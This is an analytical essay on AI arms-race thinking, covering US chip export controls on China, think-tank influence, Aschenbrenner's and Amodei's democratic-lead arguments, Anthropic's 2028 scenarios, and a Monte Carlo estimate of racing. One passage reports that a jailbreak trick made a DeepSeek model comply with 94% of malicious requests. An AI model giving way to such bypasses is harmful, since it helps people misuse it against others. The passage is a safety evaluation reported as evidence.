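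Germany had considered a similar project and rejected it in June 1942. Its physicists expected to need three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. They also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. After Germany surrendered, the Americans carried on, and three months later they bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Belfield suggests that the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though this is necessarily a guess. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned on learning that there was no German programme to deter.

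Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, during the missile scare of the late 1950s, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite. Secret estimates led him to expect the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961 at the latest. When he learned that the real total was much lower, he changed his view of Soviet intentions as well as Soviet strength. The Soviets could have built many more in that time, which suggested to him that they were not planning a Hitler-like conquest. But the new estimate was classified above top secret, so few people learned of it, and the American buildup did not slow.

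Belfield was struck by how familiar life at RAND sounded. Its staff were very clever, worked seventy-hour weeks and believed they were saving the world. Ellsberg and a colleague didn't join the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it, and Belfield had heard people worried about AI say the same.

He feared that these people would come to believe in an "AGI gap", meaning that an opponent had more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, and would then call for a sprint to AGI costing perhaps $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely sprint was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. He advised them to check that a rival was really sprinting, to be wary of secrecy, and to remember that governments can't sprint without experts. Evidence of a foreign sprint might include researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large purchases of compute, and government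 budgets. He credited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, with deflating some of the rhetoric about China.

In the comments under *Are you really in a race?*, one reader raised a serious objection, that Belfield was judging with hindsight. The reader argued that nobody in 1939 could rule out a murderous regime getting the bomb first, and that when the worst outcome is that bad, it can be right to act on a fear that turns out to be false. Belfield agreed that starting the project was defensible, but he complained that better information in 1942 would have helped, and that learning the fear was false didn't stop the buildup.

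Another reader objected that Belfield had mentioned but not discussed errors in the opposite direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build a nuclear bomb, when they did it within four years of the war's end. Belfield conceded that his examples couldn't show which mistake is more common, and said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not establish a pattern. His history therefore shows that experts can be wrong about a race and that a project is hard to stop once it is under way, but it doesn't show how likely it is that a particular race is imaginary. In July 2022 he and a co-author made this narrower claim explicit in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where they accepted that not all sprints are mistaken and urged governments to gather intelligence about their rivals and assess it soberly.

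### What if a rival refused?

The norm against racing remained strong in published writing, but Hagendorff judged in 2019 that an AI race had "long since established itself" despite the public calls for cooperation. The norm's supporters also had no full answer to a rival who kept racing. OpenAI had promised to help a trustworthy competitor, but this promise didn't cover untrustworthy ones. Askell and colleagues wanted to reduce what a company loses by being careful when its competitors are not. That helps a company whose competitors let it down, but few governments would think any measure could make the loss of a decisive strategic advantage small.

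Tomasik proposed verification and enforcement for states, but he doubted that they would work. By 2022 some researchers were studying whether rivals could enforce an agreement themselves. *The IAEA Solution* (2022) examines whether each state would keep its promise because the other would start racing again if it didn't. For this to work, the states must be able to detect cheating, and the cheater must not be able to win before the other side responds. The second condition is doubtful if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

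None of these writers argued that one country should reach AGI first. Tomasik came closest to discussing the idea when he mentioned people who wanted the United States to keep a monopoly on military nanotechnology to prevent conflict. He doubted that anyone could contain the technology this way, and he sympathised with proposals for inspections. The Asilomar signatories rejected superintelligence for the benefit of one state, but their principle, like Bostrom's, left open which state might build it.

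The papers' silence on whether America should win is weaker evidence of researchers' views than it looks, since people who thought it should had little reason to write papers about avoiding races. Belfield reported that some people in the field already held two beliefs that could justify seeking a lead, and he didn't deny either. They believed that China had too few alignment researchers and that authoritarian governments would misuse AI. He advised checking that China was really sprinting before joining a sprint, but gave much less guidance on what to do if it was. He had also written that the atomic scientists were "arguably right" to start work on the bomb, given what they knew at the time.

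## How did AI safety researchers come to support chip controls on China?

Most of the cooperative proposals of the previous decade needed a rival to make a promise and keep it, but the United States could impose controls on AI chips without China's agreement. In October 2022 it barred its companies from selling China their best AI chips and the machines for making them. People with ties to the AI safety community had argued for such limits since at least 2020, and some of them were working in the White House when the rules came out.

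### Why compute looked like a lever

Training an AI model takes algorithms, data and compute. Researchers publish many of their algorithms, and datasets are easy to copy. But chips are physical objects that companies have to make and ship, so a government can count them and stop them at a border.

The chips also come from very few places. According to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023), American companies design the most advanced ones, and manufacturers build them with tools from allied countries. A few governments acting together could therefore cut off a country's supply.

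Chip controls matter partly because developers need so many chips to train a leading model. OpenAI used about 25,000 to train GPT-4, and by 2030 a single leading model might need millions, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Smuggling on that scale is hard to hide. The controls become less effective if developers learn to do more with fewer chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with the strong models it released despite them in late 2024 and early 2025.

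The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of chip controls to people who worried about AI alignment, citing Bostrom's paper on openness and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and others. At first the aim was to stop anyone, including terrorists, from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 attention settled on China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or gain a strategic advantage by reaching AGI first. The essay opposes the controls and considers this shift misguided. The shift also changed the purpose of the restrictions, because export controls slow only foreign developers, whereas a licence for large training runs would slow American ones too.

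### From a think tank to the White House

Much of the detailed case for controls came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Belfield credited with deflating some of the rhetoric about China. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute and then run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

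Open Philanthropy provided most of CSET's funding. It recommended $55 million over five years to launch the centre in 2019, according to *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It later added $8 million, and in August 2021 another $38.9 million over three years, for a total of $101.9 million. CSET gave the last grant as $42 million, which would make the total $105 million. Open Philanthropy listed the 2021 grant under its work on risks from advanced AI, so it regarded CSET at least partly as spending on AI safety. It also funded RAND, which Matheny went on to lead, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer, which reports both, is also funded mainly by Open Philanthropy.

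CSET's staff and alumni argued for controls in public. Davis (2023) collected the evidence in *Longtermists are pushing a new Cold War with China*, an article for the left-wing magazine Jacobin. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a CSET brief in February 2020 recommending tighter controls. In September 2020 Matheny urged a House committee to adopt "multilateral export controls on the semiconductor manufacturing equipment needed to produce advanced chips". Saif Khan of CSET made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the White House's National Security Council the next month.

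The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, took the same position in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Matheny was a member. It called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics. It also recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI. The controls thus reached policymakers in Washington as part of a plan to get ahead of China.

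In 2021 and 2022, Matheny was a deputy assistant to the president and head of national security in the White House's science and technology office. Transformer, citing a WIRED investigation, attributes the key work on the controls to a few people who overlapped at the White House and at CSET, among them Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports that several former officials credited Chhabra's skill and determination with getting the policy through. The White House wanted to restrict more items, while the Commerce Department, which promotes trade, wanted a narrower list. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later described export controls as "speed bumps" and trying to hold China back as "a fool's errand".

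Buchanan became a White House adviser on AI. In a December 2024 interview published in The Cipher Brief (2024), he cited the chip controls as evidence that the administration had been thinking about AI before ChatGPT. The controls did come out the month before ChatGPT. According to Transformer, concern about AGI partly drove the policy from the start but spread among senior officials only after ChatGPT.

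It is harder to say whether the controls would have happened without CSET. The Trump administration had already sanctioned the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should seek "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls. The government already wanted to hold China back, and CSET most likely influenced how it did so and who carried it out.

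### Chips and the machines that make them

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to several stages of production. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describe the main parts:

- Chips. Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their high-end AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, to China.
- Factories. The rules restricted tools for plants that make advanced chips, including those with finFET transistors, a design that powerful processors need.
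- People. Americans could not provide services to advanced plants, including those making certain kinds of memory chip.
- Toolmakers. China could not buy American goods, software or technology for developing its own chipmaking machines.

Each part of the controls blocks a way around the one before, because a country that can't buy chips will try to make them, and one that can't buy chipmaking machines will try to build them.

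Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines work differently, though. Suppose a country needs a million AI chips a year, makes 200,000 and imports the rest. A ban on chips alone cuts its supply to 200,000 at once, but it also leaves local manufacturers with 800,000 unfilled orders, and with foreign machines they might reach a million in a few years. A ban on machines alone doesn't affect this year's supply, but it keeps local output near 200,000, so the country still depends on imports that the exporter can cut off later.

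Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and later became its interim executive director, told Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the strategically sound case had been for controlling chipmaking equipment, because that creates a real chokepoint. She thinks policymakers mistakenly shifted their focus to the chips themselves and implemented the equipment controls poorly. She said there had been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is", partly because hurting China was one of the few aims that politicians of both parties shared.

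She blames the people who carried out CSET's original proposal, not the proposal itself, which is convenient for CSET. But Matheny, in his testimony, and the 2021 commission both asked for controls on equipment, which supports her account of the original case. The drift from that case also began early, since the first set of rules already covered chips.

The missing goal matters because different goals call for different rules. A government that only wanted to keep chips out of Chinese weapons could restrict a short list of chips, while one that wanted to be first to AGI would have to restrict compute much more widely. One that wanted China to depend on American technology might sell it chips but withhold the machines used to make them. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to make its own. His argument counts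 against controls on chips, but not against controls on chipmaking machines.

### Were the safety funders hawkish?

In November 2024, after a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, some effective altruists asked whether their movement was partly to blame. Much of the argument took place on *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), Ben West's page for short posts on the EA Forum. The user MichaelDickens wrote that the overwhelming majority of effective altruists in AI safety thought arms races were bad. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he had heard rumours that many policy specialists around Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years and that several leaders agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. He thought the rumours only about 50% likely to be true, and asked Matheny and others to clarify their positions.

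Another user, Dicentra, remembered CSET very differently. Dicentra said it was known for being "very anti-escalatory" and had done substantial early research showing that China's AI was less advanced than Washington believed. Effective altruists had supported this work partly because they thought false fears made an arms race more likely. Some of the same people backed export controls, which Dicentra considered more ambiguous. Habryka answered that the controls were "a pretty central example of hawkishness" and that everything written about them was motivated mainly by beating China in AI capabilities. He did credit Toner with trying to dispel hawkish views. Dicentra partly agreed, saying that some of these people had sought dominance over China, but by setting China back, without necessarily bringing the United States closer to AGI.

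These two memories are compatible. A researcher can tell officials that China is behind and also want to keep it there. In his Senate testimony, Khan urged the United States to work with competitors, including China, to "avoid races to the bottom", and also to restrict its own exports tightly. The commenters mainly disagreed about whether slowing a rival counts as racing. Dicentra's distinction is reasonable, because a government that only slows its rival doesn't shorten the time left for safety research. But it describes only some supporters' hopes. Sullivan gave a different reason, telling The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that frontier AI will bring military and intelligence advantages "that America should never surrender to China".

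Others in the thread disagreed about how common the desire to beat China had been. A user called AGB remembered it as the mainstream position just before ChatGPT, but West replied that this didn't match his experience. Habryka had the impression that people mostly adopted it after working in Washington, where seeming friendly to China is a disadvantage. He also thought that many of them saw an AI aligned with China's values as about as bad as a catastrophic failure of alignment. Someone who believes this might accept a 5% risk of misalignment to avoid a larger chance of a Chinese victory. MichaelDickens found the premise unreasonable because China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good experiences.

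These accounts are recollections, some of them second-hand, and nobody in the thread produced internal documents from Open Philanthropy. The public record shows that Open Philanthropy funded people who argued for the controls, but not that it funded CSET to bring the controls about.

The left-wing magazine Jacobin drew a harsher conclusion. Its February 2024 article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* accused the Biden administration of having an "open-door policy" for effective altruist think tanks, which had used it to present AI as a new arms race. The article argued that the movement's American critics had focused on domestic harms, such as racist and sexist assumptions in AI, and neglected the movement's part in economic hostility towards China. It also said the 2022 rules gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. The careers and testimony that Davis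 had gathered the year before do show influence, but "directed" goes too far, given that the White House and the Commerce Department were in dispute and that Congress and Sullivan strongly wanted the controls for their own reasons. Habryka, who quoted Davis's 2023 article at length in the forum thread, thought it "quite biased" but partly in line with what he had heard.

### Buying time or starting a race

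In the 2013 race model, the leader takes more care over safety when its lead is larger and less when enmity between the competitors is greater. Export controls probably increase both the lead and the enmity. Supporters and opponents of the controls disagree, in effect, about which increase is larger.

There is fair evidence that the controls widened the American lead. Toner estimated in September 2025 that China was about nine months behind, perhaps more, and said the controls had made it very difficult for Chinese companies to get as much compute as their American competitors. The blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that safety should also cover abuses by people who use AI, so keeping chips from a government that violates human rights counts as safety work.

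It is much less clear that anyone is using the extra time for safety. A nine-month lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and the controls do not require American companies to slow down. *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats the controls as half of a strategy whose other half is to build up American compute and reach AGI. Wired-GOV's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment on bills to tighten the controls, says the policy is meant to give the United States more time to advance its own AI capabilities.

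In a comment on *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024), Karthik Tadepalli argued that the controls start a race. He called them "a declaration of hostility" and said they force the American and Chinese economies apart, which leaves each country with less to lose from an arms race. He concluded that anyone who backed the controls must find an arms race acceptable. Habryka thought this was too strong, but he had expected the controls to make a race more likely. When effective altruists celebrated them as a great success, he began to suspect that the movement's future work on AI policy would do more harm than good.

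In the spring of 2024, Xi Jinping warned Biden that he would not "sit back and watch" if the United States kept trying to stall China's technology, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Who's Winning America's 'Tech War' With China?*. By May 2025, China had retaliated by banning exports of some critical minerals and rare earths. The Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

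CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* replies that China had decided to replace American chips about two years before Trump first took office. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created China's drive for self-sufficiency, but a weaker one to the claim that they intensified it, because the same article says that China "doubled down" after the earlier trade war and sanctions. Relations were also bad for other reasons. Toner recalled that nearly all official talks stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan two months before the controls.

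China's mineral bans and chip subsidies are what one would expect in a trade war, and they don't show that Beijing began a sprint to AGI. Toner saw little sign that China's leaders expected AGI soon. The evidence that the controls hurt relations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they started the race safety researchers feared. If China's leaders did come to believe in AGI, though, they would have reason to take the controls into account.

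In December 2025 Trump announced that he would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Sullivan told The New York Times, "This decision is nuts." Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, a claim that now looks wrong. In *alesziegler's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, alesziegler asked whether easing the controls was really bad for humanity. Many people whose judgment alesziegler respected had said it was very bad, but to alesziegler their arguments "just don't make sense."

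## What is the argument for a democratic lead?

The best-developed answer to alesziegler is the argument for a democratic lead, which treats chip controls as one way to keep the United States and its allies ahead of authoritarian states, chiefly China. Its supporters in AI safety agree that races are dangerous. They expect a race anyway, and think the safest way through it is for democracies to be far ahead. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

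1. Advanced AI is near, probably only a few years away.
2. It will decide which states hold power.
3. An authoritarian state would use it for repression or conquest.
4. When rivals are nearly level, they all cut corners on safety.
5. So a wide democratic lead serves both freedom and safety.

The premises about power and repression are reasons for democracies to come first, even by a day. Only the premise about corner-cutting is a reason to want a wide lead, and it matters most to people who fear misalignment. The conclusion also assumes that China would not reliably keep an agreement to slow down, since otherwise nobody would need to get ahead of it for the sake of safety. It assumes too that the leader would use part of its lead to be careful, since otherwise the lead would not help safety.

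### A lead that buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner combined these arguments in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died.

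Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a country two years ahead would have roughly the advantage the coalition had in the Gulf War. He thought it could even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them. The Gulf War shows that a gap of decades can decide a war, but whether a two-year lead could do the same depends on his forecast of the speed-up. If AI only doubled the pace of military progress, a two-year lead would be worth four years.

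Aschenbrenner mostly feared that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Robots that always obeyed would remove that check and the risk of a coup or an uprising, so a regime that had them might never end. Aschenbrenner wrote that he believed in democracy because he didn't know what the right values were and wanted societies to remain able to correct their mistakes. He also admitted that he did not know what China's leaders intended. His evidence about them, including mass surveillance and the detention of a million Uyghurs, is much stronger on domestic repression than on plans for foreign conquest.

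He argued that a lead would give safety researchers time. He thought they might need to delay by perhaps six months at a critical point, while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, to make sure the systems were still under control. A country two years ahead could do this and still lead by a year and a half, but a country only two months ahead could not, and would keep racing for fear of its rival. He called this the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead. His argument matches the main lesson of the 2013 race model, that a bigger gap allows more safety.

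He called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear weapons because both kept thousands, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a small secret violation could be enough to win, and a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by cheating.

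Aschenbrenner therefore wanted to negotiate late. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on dangerous uses. The plan is weakest just before the offer, when Aschenbrenner himself expected "tremendous" incentives for a first strike. A government that believed it was about to lose permanently might attack before the offer was made.

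### The carrot and the stick

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mainly about the good that AI could do in fields such as medicine and economic development. It also describes the entente strategy, which gives the rest of the world a larger role than Aschenbrenner's plan does. Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes the main passage on the strategy to attack it.

Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies first gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to build military superiority (the stick) and offer a growing group of countries a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that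 offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off if they stopped competing and accepted the benefits. At best, he hoped, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Aschenbrenner would have made his offer to China after the contest was all but over. Amodei's coalition would first win over everybody else, so that the pressure on China would come partly from isolation rather than, as in Aschenbrenner's plan, from fear of defeat. But the coalition's offer is only attractive while it has something that nobody else can supply. A country that could get nearly as good AI from China, at a lower price and with no conditions about democracy, would have much less reason to join. Anthropic later treated this as a serious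 possibility.

Tegmark reads "scaling quickly" as racing to build AGI. It does go further than chip controls, because it also shortens the time left for safety research. Amodei addressed this problem a few months later.

### Slowing China instead of speeding up

Amodei and Pottinger (2025) made the argument to the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in the Wall Street Journal in January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. He and Amodei predicted that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and could do work that takes people months or years, including designing weapons. They argued that this gave Trump the chance to secure a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world.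 The article did more to bring the case to Republicans and attach a date to it than to develop its reasoning.

Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best at much lower cost, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Some people concluded that good AI no longer needed many chips, which would have made the controls pointless. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered even more.

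Amodei argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend at least as much as before and train better models, because smarter models are so valuable. Suppose $10 million buys a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and $100 million buys one that solves 60%. If a new method doubles training efficiency, those models cost $5 million and $50 million, and a company that still spends $100 million gets a better one. Once everyone has learned the method, the country with more chips still has the better model. Amodei thought costs had been falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's model came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so its low cost roughly fit that trend.

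Amodei then estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips by then, but it was unclear whether Chinese companies would. If they did, the world would be bipolar, and he thought that China, even at parity, could take the lead in everything by putting more of its talent, money and attention into military uses. If they didn't, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI.

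He thought only well-enforced controls could prevent the bipolar world. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, and some were probably smuggled. He argued that trade on that scale can be hidden but $100 billion of it can't. In a footnote he added that the aim was to deny authoritarian states military dominance, not the benefits of AI for science and medicine.

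The argument depends heavily on Amodei's claim that China would turn parity into dominance, which he supported only briefly, by pointing to China's industrial base and military-strategic advantages. Without that claim, a bipolar world might look more like the Cold War, which was very dangerous but which neither side won by force.

In February 2025 Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei how he could support export controls after he and others in the AI safety community had warned about races for years. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". If the United States and China were nearly even, he argued, both would have every reason to keep going. Opponents of AI laws in the United States were already saying that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". He concluded that a country that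 wants to regulate its own AI must first be ahead.

He expected that getting there would require some acceleration, but he preferred export controls because they widen the gap with less harm to safety. If the United States were two years ahead, he suggested, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He was not confident about this and said "it may be futile".

He did not rule out cooperation, but he thought treaties might make things only about 10% safer because no authority stood above the two countries. He believed that only truly convincing evidence of a danger to civilisation would make both governments stop, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first priority should be to produce it.

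In the essay, American companies use their lead to build better AI, which makes the lead last. In the interview, they use some of it to make AI safer. Computing time that goes to safety can't also go to extending the lead, so a lead used this way would be less durable than the one in the essay.

The case for controls also depends on advanced AI arriving soon. Nvidia argued that controls create customers for Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but called this "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can't answer Nvidia this way, because by then the controls might have led China to build its own chip industry.

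### From five dangers to a target for 2028

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, is about what could go wrong. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing somewhere in about 2027. He would worry that they might have hostile goals of their own, that terrorists might use them to cause destruction, and that a powerful actor might use them to seize power. He would also worry that, even if they were peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment or change the world so quickly that it became unstable.

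A Chinese victory would be one case of the seizure of power Amodei warned about, but his examples were "a dictator or rogue corporate actor", so he did not think the danger came only from foreign governments. He called for strict export controls and legal limits on AI surveillance. The danger from within a democracy complicates the argument for a democratic lead, because an AI built there is better for freedom only if nobody there uses it to take power.

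The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supported the export controls but doubted that such an adversarial framing would lead to good outcomes. He also put the chance of the kind of AI Amodei described arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10%. Amodei had become less definite too. In January 2025 he and Pottinger thought such AI was likely by 2027, but a year later he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away and might also take considerably longer.

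In May 2026 the company gave the argument a number. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. It describes two versions of that year:

| | Democracies have a commanding lead | China is neck and neck |
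|---|---|---|
| American policy before 2028 | Tighter chip controls and action against copying | Loopholes stay open, or controls loosen |
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| World market | American AI almost everywhere except in a few autocracies | Cheaper Chinese AI and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Defenders in democracies close off ways in for Chinese hackers | Chinese military hackers get into more critical infrastructure |

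Amodei's plan to win countries' support by sharing the benefits of AI also fails in the second scenario, because countries that need cheap AI can get it from China. Anthropic therefore counts the spread of American AI abroad as one of four parts of the competition, alongside having the most capable models, adoption at home and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers having the most capable models the most important.

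The company's main evidence is America's lead in compute. It cites an analysis, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei's chip output will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if the United States tightens its restrictions. Aschenbrenner had thought there was a good chance that China would make enough advanced chips within a few years, and these figures suggest that he was too pessimistic about the controls. The comparison with Huawei leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which would widen the gap, but also the American chips that Chinese companies smuggle in, buy legally or rent abroad, which would narrow it.

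Such a large gap in compute seems hard to reconcile with a gap of only several months between models. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies get around the controls. It cites an American prosecution over $2.5 billion of diverted servers, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which the controls don't reach. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Chinese companies also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. If this explanation is right, closing the loopholes would widen the lead considerably, but it would do less if Chinese researchers are instead making better use of fewer chips. Anthropic accepts that they are innovating, but argues that finding better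 methods takes a lot of compute, so the country with more chips will find more of them.

Anthropic used its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, to illustrate the value of a lead. The model, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic wrote that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. This is good evidence that being first matters, although a lead in hacking tools is far from enough for world domination.

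Anthropic also rejected the word "race", because it could give the false impression that "there is a finish line", after which one side has won for good. It expected an ongoing contest for advantage, whereas Aschenbrenner thought that whoever reached superintelligence first could quickly become unbeatable. If there is no finish line, a country can recover from falling behind for a year, and the case for hurrying is weaker. But Anthropic also wrote of a chance to "lock in" a self-reinforcing lead, which would be much like a finish line if others couldn't undo it.

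On safety, Anthropic repeated the argument that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It added evidence that Chinese companies take less care. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. When testers at a US government centre used a common trick to bypass a DeepSeek model's safeguards, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These tests measure how easily people can misuse a model and provide little evidence about whether it might escape control. DeepSeek was behind when it released that model, so the evidence doesn't suggest that Chinese companies become more careful when they trail.

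Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and believes they are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. However, its three recommendations are to close the loopholes in the controls, prevent distillation and export American AI. None requires American companies to use any of the lead for safety, and in the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the lead is still growing in 2028. In an essay that September, Amodei discussed how democracies might slow down.

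### An attempt to calculate whether racing is better

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) points out that a country could finish ahead of China without being better off for having raced. The argument for a democratic lead therefore has to compare racing with the alternatives.

One of the few people to do this with numbers was niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a post on the EA Forum. niplav was frustrated by vague arguments about racing and ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range of plausible values, many thousands of times, and averages the results. Extinction counted as 0. A future in which an international consortium built transformative AI without time pressure counted as 1, on average. These were the average inputs, with the expected value that follows from them:

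| Who builds transformative AI first | Chance of catastrophe | Value without catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, with the US not racing | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

niplav assumed that China was a year behind. Racing scored 0.754 on average and not racing scored 0.722, which surprised niplav, who had expected the opposite. The United States could also try to persuade China to join the consortium. With a 10% chance of success this scored 0.748, slightly worse than racing, and with a 20% chance it scored 0.774. niplav concluded that campaigning for a consortium is better than racing if it has at least a 20% chance of succeeding. But 20% was only the next value that niplav tried. The averages put the break-even point at about 13%, which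 makes the case for diplomacy stronger than the post suggests.

The high values for a Chinese victory are unusual. niplav thought most of humanity's future value would depend on what happens over a very long time, and that it might not matter much in the end which country was dominant during the transition. niplav also estimated a 35% chance that people in the American government would use such AI to seize power. Some of the reasons are less convincing, such as the claim that the People's Republic had not started any wars, which overlooks its 1979 invasion of Vietnam.

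The estimate favours racing, even though it values a Chinese future so highly, because of the chances of catastrophe it uses. The averages imply that the United States won only about 53% of the simulated races, because the arrival dates varied so much that a one-year lead made little difference. Given those odds, a 10% risk after an American victory and a 20% risk after a Chinese one give a race a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, the same as when China builds the technology alone. People oppose racing mainly because they think it adds danger, but in this model it adds none overall. If the risk after an American victory were about 16% instead of 10%, racing would lose its advantage.

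niplav also believed that the true risk after an American victory was about 55%, far above the figure in the model. With that number, racing would score only 0.43 even if the United States were certain to win. Leaving the field to China would then be better, unless a Chinese project that wasn't racing had at least an even chance of ending in catastrophe.

Some readers also objected that the model leaves out how each country responds to the other. If both would prefer to go slowly, they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and a calculation that holds China's behaviour fixed leaves out the gains from cooperating. niplav agreed but didn't know how to include this. Others pointed out that the model compares racing with the United States stopping while China carries on, which few supporters of a pause want. One reader thought the result was falsely precise because niplav had chosen so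 many of the inputs by feel. Another argued that a year's lead should count for more, because whatever delayed one country would probably delay the other. niplav changed the model to reflect this and reported that the results barely moved, which is surprising because a United States that won every race would score 0.86.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simpler comparison, using made-up numbers for illustration, shows which estimates matter most. A good democratic outcome has a value of 1, misalignment has a value of 0, and a future in which an authoritarian state controls advanced AI has a value of *v*, somewhere between the two.

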